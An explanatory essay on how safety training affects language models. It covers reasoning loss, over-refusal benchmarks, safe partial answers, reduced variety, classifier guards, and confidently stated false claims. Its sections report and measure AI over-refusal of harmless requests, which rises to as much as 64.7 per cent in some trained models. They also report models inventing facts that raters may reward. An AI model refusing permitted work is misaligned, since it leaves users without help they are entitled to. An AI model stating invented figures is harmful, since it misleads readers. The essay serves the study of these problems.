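The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model called s1.1 and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning. In the other, called SafeChain, the model learned from long reasoning about each question. Accuracy is the average on three tests of mathematics and science:

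| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. Since every example paired a question with a few stock lines of reasoning, the model may have learned to reason less about everything. The reasoned refusals reduced accuracy much less, but they prevented only about half of the harmful answers. In another model, LIMO, the reasoned refusals lowered the score on a graduate-level science test from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

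Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment is better evidence that crude safety training weakens reasoning. The model saw no ordinary questions during safety training, so nothing in the data reinforced its skill at mathematics. Some of the answers they count as harmful are also debatable. One test question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which many translators and language learners have a good reason to know.

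### Methods that protect ability

Later researchers have tried to change less of the model. During safety training, one group freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Two other approaches alter the training signal instead.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. The model answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of it gets the same prompt with an added instruction, which encourages the copy to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help otherwise. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy, so it changes almost nothing where the two already agree.

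This concentrates the training on a few decisions. Fu and colleagues found that the copy's probabilities differed most from the model's in the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Certainly". Ordinary training on written examples weights every token equally, so it also trains the model to imitate the wording and reasoning of hundreds of later tokens that have little to do with whether to refuse.

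| Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Reasoning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 73.0 → 71.8 |

On average, these reasoning scores were 3 points higher than after ordinary training on the model's own safe answers. The apparent gain in Qwen3-8B came entirely from two programming tests, while its mathematics and science scores fell slightly. Training on SafeChain raised one of those programming scores by almost as much, so the improvement may have little to do with the new method. But a loss of 31 points, like the worst one in Huang's experiment, is clearly avoidable.

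The second approach modifies the gradients used to change the model's parameters, rather than its activations. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute one gradient for safety and others for abilities they want to keep, using about 200 examples of each ability. They then subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along the ability gradients. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, its safety gradient is (3, 4), and its ability gradient points along (1, 0). The method removes the 3 and changes the model along (0, 4). A small enough step in that direction improves safety and leaves the ability essentially unchanged.

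This table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Text altered to mislead models | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
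| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The method restored instruction-following almost completely, but less so in Llama 3.1 8B, where the score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and recovered only to 57.7. General knowledge was slightly worse than after ordinary training. The method protects only the qualities researchers choose to represent with examples. When they used examples of helpfulness alone, factual accuracy recovered little, but adding examples of truthfulness restored it.

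Nobody in these studies tried to protect prose style. A developer could try to preserve the model's ability to predict good fiction by adding some to the examples. That might make the model's villains less bland, though a model that predicts good fiction well may not write it well.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar subtraction with a more detailed reward. It subtracts only when safety and reasoning conflict. For the reward, a language model scores whether the reasoning recognises a harmful request, whether the text is free of harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful advice. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five tests of ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The full 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on general knowledge.

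The 7-billion-parameter model's average changed little, but its score on one of the two programming tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a much larger difference between tasks after training on preferences. The model's score fell by 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 on writing JSON (a structured data format), and 30.16 on routing requests. The losses were larger on tasks whose format differed more from the training examples.

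Safety training harms models' reasoning and knowledge much less than it did in 2022, at least on average. Ulurmak and Kurban also conclude that the research doesn't justify treating a loss of usefulness as unavoidable, and they recommend measuring safety and usefulness together. But the tests, like those for filtering and steering, hardly measure prose quality.

### Refusing harmless requests

Some of the harm from safety training now appears as refusals of harmless requests rather than as weaker reasoning. In all five models that Fu and colleagues trained, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from below 2 per cent before training to between 4 and 12 per cent afterwards.

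A result by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, helps explain why refusals are harder to fix than mathematics. They consider a developer who trains a model on a new task and on safety examples at the same time, and prove that

loss of ability ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safe answers to x from task answers to x).

The sum covers only prompts *x* that appear in both sets of examples. D(*x*) is the share of safety examples with prompt *x*, and λ is the weight the developer gives to safety. If the sets have no prompts in common, the bound is zero, so safety training need not make the model worse at the task. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn both sets perfectly and that training finds the best solution. Huang and colleagues trained on harmful questions alone, so their large losses don't contradict this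 result.

A flexible model can learn to treat mathematics problems and requests for help with a crime differently, because the two rarely look alike. But many harmless requests look like harmful ones. A crime writer and a poisoner may type the same question, and if the safety examples require a refusal while the task examples require an answer, even a highly capable model can't satisfy both.

Tests of over-refusal use prompts that look harmful but aren't. XSTest has 250 of them, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A larger test, OR-Bench, has about 80,000 machine-written prompts, including roughly 1,000 that are especially likely to cause refusals.

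Sun, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on three such tests, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The safety score is the average of two tests with harmful requests:

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| R1-Act | 49.3% | 78.8 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0 |
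| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

SAVeR² preserved the model's reasoning, but without harmless examples in the training data, it made the model refuse ten times as many harmless requests. Adding harmless examples halved these refusals but lowered the safety score by 3 points. The model still refused 39 per cent of the prompts in FalseReject, even though the harmless training examples came from the same collection. Sun, Liu and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax, but this is true only if the tax means lost reasoning.

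The trade-off varies between models. R1-Act was both less safe than STAR-1 and more likely to refuse harmless requests, so some of its refusals did not make it safer. These figures don't estimate how often people meet refusals in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to provoke them.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the test. After Fu's training, Qwen3-1.7B refused 2.9 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 20.8 per cent of those in another collection, WildBenign. A developer who checked only XSTest would have greatly underestimated how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

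### Safe partial answers

In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle borderline requests. Its earlier training taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer in full or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the new method, which the company used for GPT-5. Training now scores the answer rather than the request, and the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score.

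Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The person may want to avoid an accident or to cause one. With made-up scores, detailed instructions for producing a toxic gas get 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal gets 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A partial answer, which names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after an accident, gets 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7. With *b* at 0.2, the optimum of RLHF multiplies the odds of the partial answer against the refusal by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12.

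OpenAI reports that this made models safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and more helpful overall. That is plausible because the model no longer has to guess the user's intentions from one sentence. The usefulness reward in SAVeR² similarly gives credit to refusals that come with constructive advice.

This approach eases the conflict in Chen and colleagues' bound by making the safe answer more like the useful one. But it may make the remaining loss of usefulness harder to detect. Tests of over-refusal usually count refusals, so a vague answer that leaves out the important part can pass as a full one. For a pharmacist asking about a dangerous dose, general advice to consult a professional is about as unhelpful as a refusal.

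### Less varied writing

Training can make a model's answers less varied even if the model still answers every request. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF helped models cope with unfamiliar tasks but made their answers less varied than those of models trained only on examples. In studies of story writing, training on preferences improved the stories but made them more alike.

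*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found this sameness across models from different companies. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Each answer may be good on its own, so someone who read only one would notice nothing wrong, but a teacher whose 30 pupils all used chatbots would notice the repetition.

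*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces the problem partly to the raters. People tend to prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. The formula for RLHF's optimum shows what such a preference does. Suppose that an answer's reward is its true quality, *q*, plus a bonus for familiarity, a × ln P(answer), where P is the original model's probability. Putting this into the formula gives

P*(answer) ∝ P(answer)^(1 + a/b) × e^(q/b).

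Among equally good answers, the exponent makes common ones more common and rare ones rarer. For example, three equally good opening lines for a story might have original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If *a* is twice *b*, the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This has the same effect as applying a low temperature to whole answers. A stronger penalty (a higher *b*) would preserve more variety because it brings the exponent closer to 1.

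The researchers propose asking the model for several answers, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. Training had therefore made unusual answers unlikely without erasing them, so at least part of the loss of variety is reversible. But most users won't think to prompt a model this way.

It is unclear how much of this loss is due to safety training, since a preference for familiar text would affect a model trained only to be helpful just as much. Janiak and colleagues compared four methods of training LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on preferences, using a mixture of ordinary and safety examples. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and combined three measures of how much the answers differed. The methods scored similarly on this combined measure but differed considerably in safety. That suggests a method can improve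 safety without making answers more alike, but the researchers didn't compare the same method with and without the safety examples. Such a comparison would show whether safety training in particular makes villains blander, or whether all rating-based training does.

### Classifiers around a model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request, another checks the reply, and the system blocks the exchange if either detects something dangerous. The classifiers don't alter the model's prose in the exchanges the system allows. However, the system wrongly blocks some requests and uses extra computing power.

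Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system meant mainly to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. With the system in place, refusals of real requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and each reply needed 23.7 per cent more computing. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused about 0.05 per cent of real requests and needed roughly 1 per cent more computing.

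Most of the saving in computing comes from checking exchanges in two stages. A test that needs very little computing screens every exchange, using activations the model has already computed, and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the larger classifier needs a quarter as much computing as the model and checks 2 per cent of exchanges, it adds 0.5 per cent to the average computing per exchange.

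A low rate of refusals can still mean many mistakes. A service with a million harmless requests a day would block about 3,800 of them at a rate of 0.38 per cent, and about 500 at the newer system's 0.05 per cent. If only 100 requests a day were dangerous, most of the blocked users would be innocent even at the lower rate. Those innocent users would probably include many biologists and chemists, whose work resembles what the classifiers look for.

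These drawbacks have clearly shrunk, but for an unusually well-defined kind of harm. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in almost any conversation. A classifier for abuse or manipulation would have to take context into account, as with the earlier message about keeping chats secret. Guard models designed to do this still make more mistakes than native speakers.

### Persuasive claims that are false

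RLHF can reduce some falsehoods. When InstructGPT summarised a text or answered questions about it, 21 per cent of its answers contained invented information, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters can check every statement in such answers against the text, which they can't do when a model produces a dozen statistics about immigration from memory.

If raters are as poor at noticing falsehoods as the participants in Hackenburg's debates, they would reward a confidently stated but invented figure as much as a real one. If long lists of facts also impress them, training on their ratings could increase both the number of claims and the number of errors.

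Reasoning models may make the problem worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) warns that these models' errors can seem more credible because the answers are better structured and more coherent. It also cites several studies in which reasoning models invented facts more often than other models did.

The kind of safety training that Huang, Fu and both groups led by Sun tested mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A request for the case against a carbon tax isn't harmful, so a safe model should answer it. If the answer contains six false statistics, the guard models that score safety will normally still pass it, because they check for dangerous content and not for factual errors. Safety training can even reduce accuracy, as in the fall from 3.3 to 0.5 per cent on short factual questions.

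For this purpose, the most promising part of these methods is the reward for correct answers. SAVeR² runs the model's programs and checks its mathematical results, so a persuasive but wrong solution gets no reward. A developer could extend this to factual claims by having a model with web search check each one, much as Hackenburg's group did to measure accuracy. The reward would need to subtract points for false claims as well as add them for true ones, or the model could still raise its score by making more claims of both kinds.

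Such training would probably make models less persuasive. Most of the changes that increased persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments also lowered accuracy, and a model that can use only claims to which it assigns high confidence will sometimes run out of claims to make. This would matter little to a user who wants to know whether a carbon tax works, but it would hurt a company that sells persuasion, which therefore has little reason to train its models this way.
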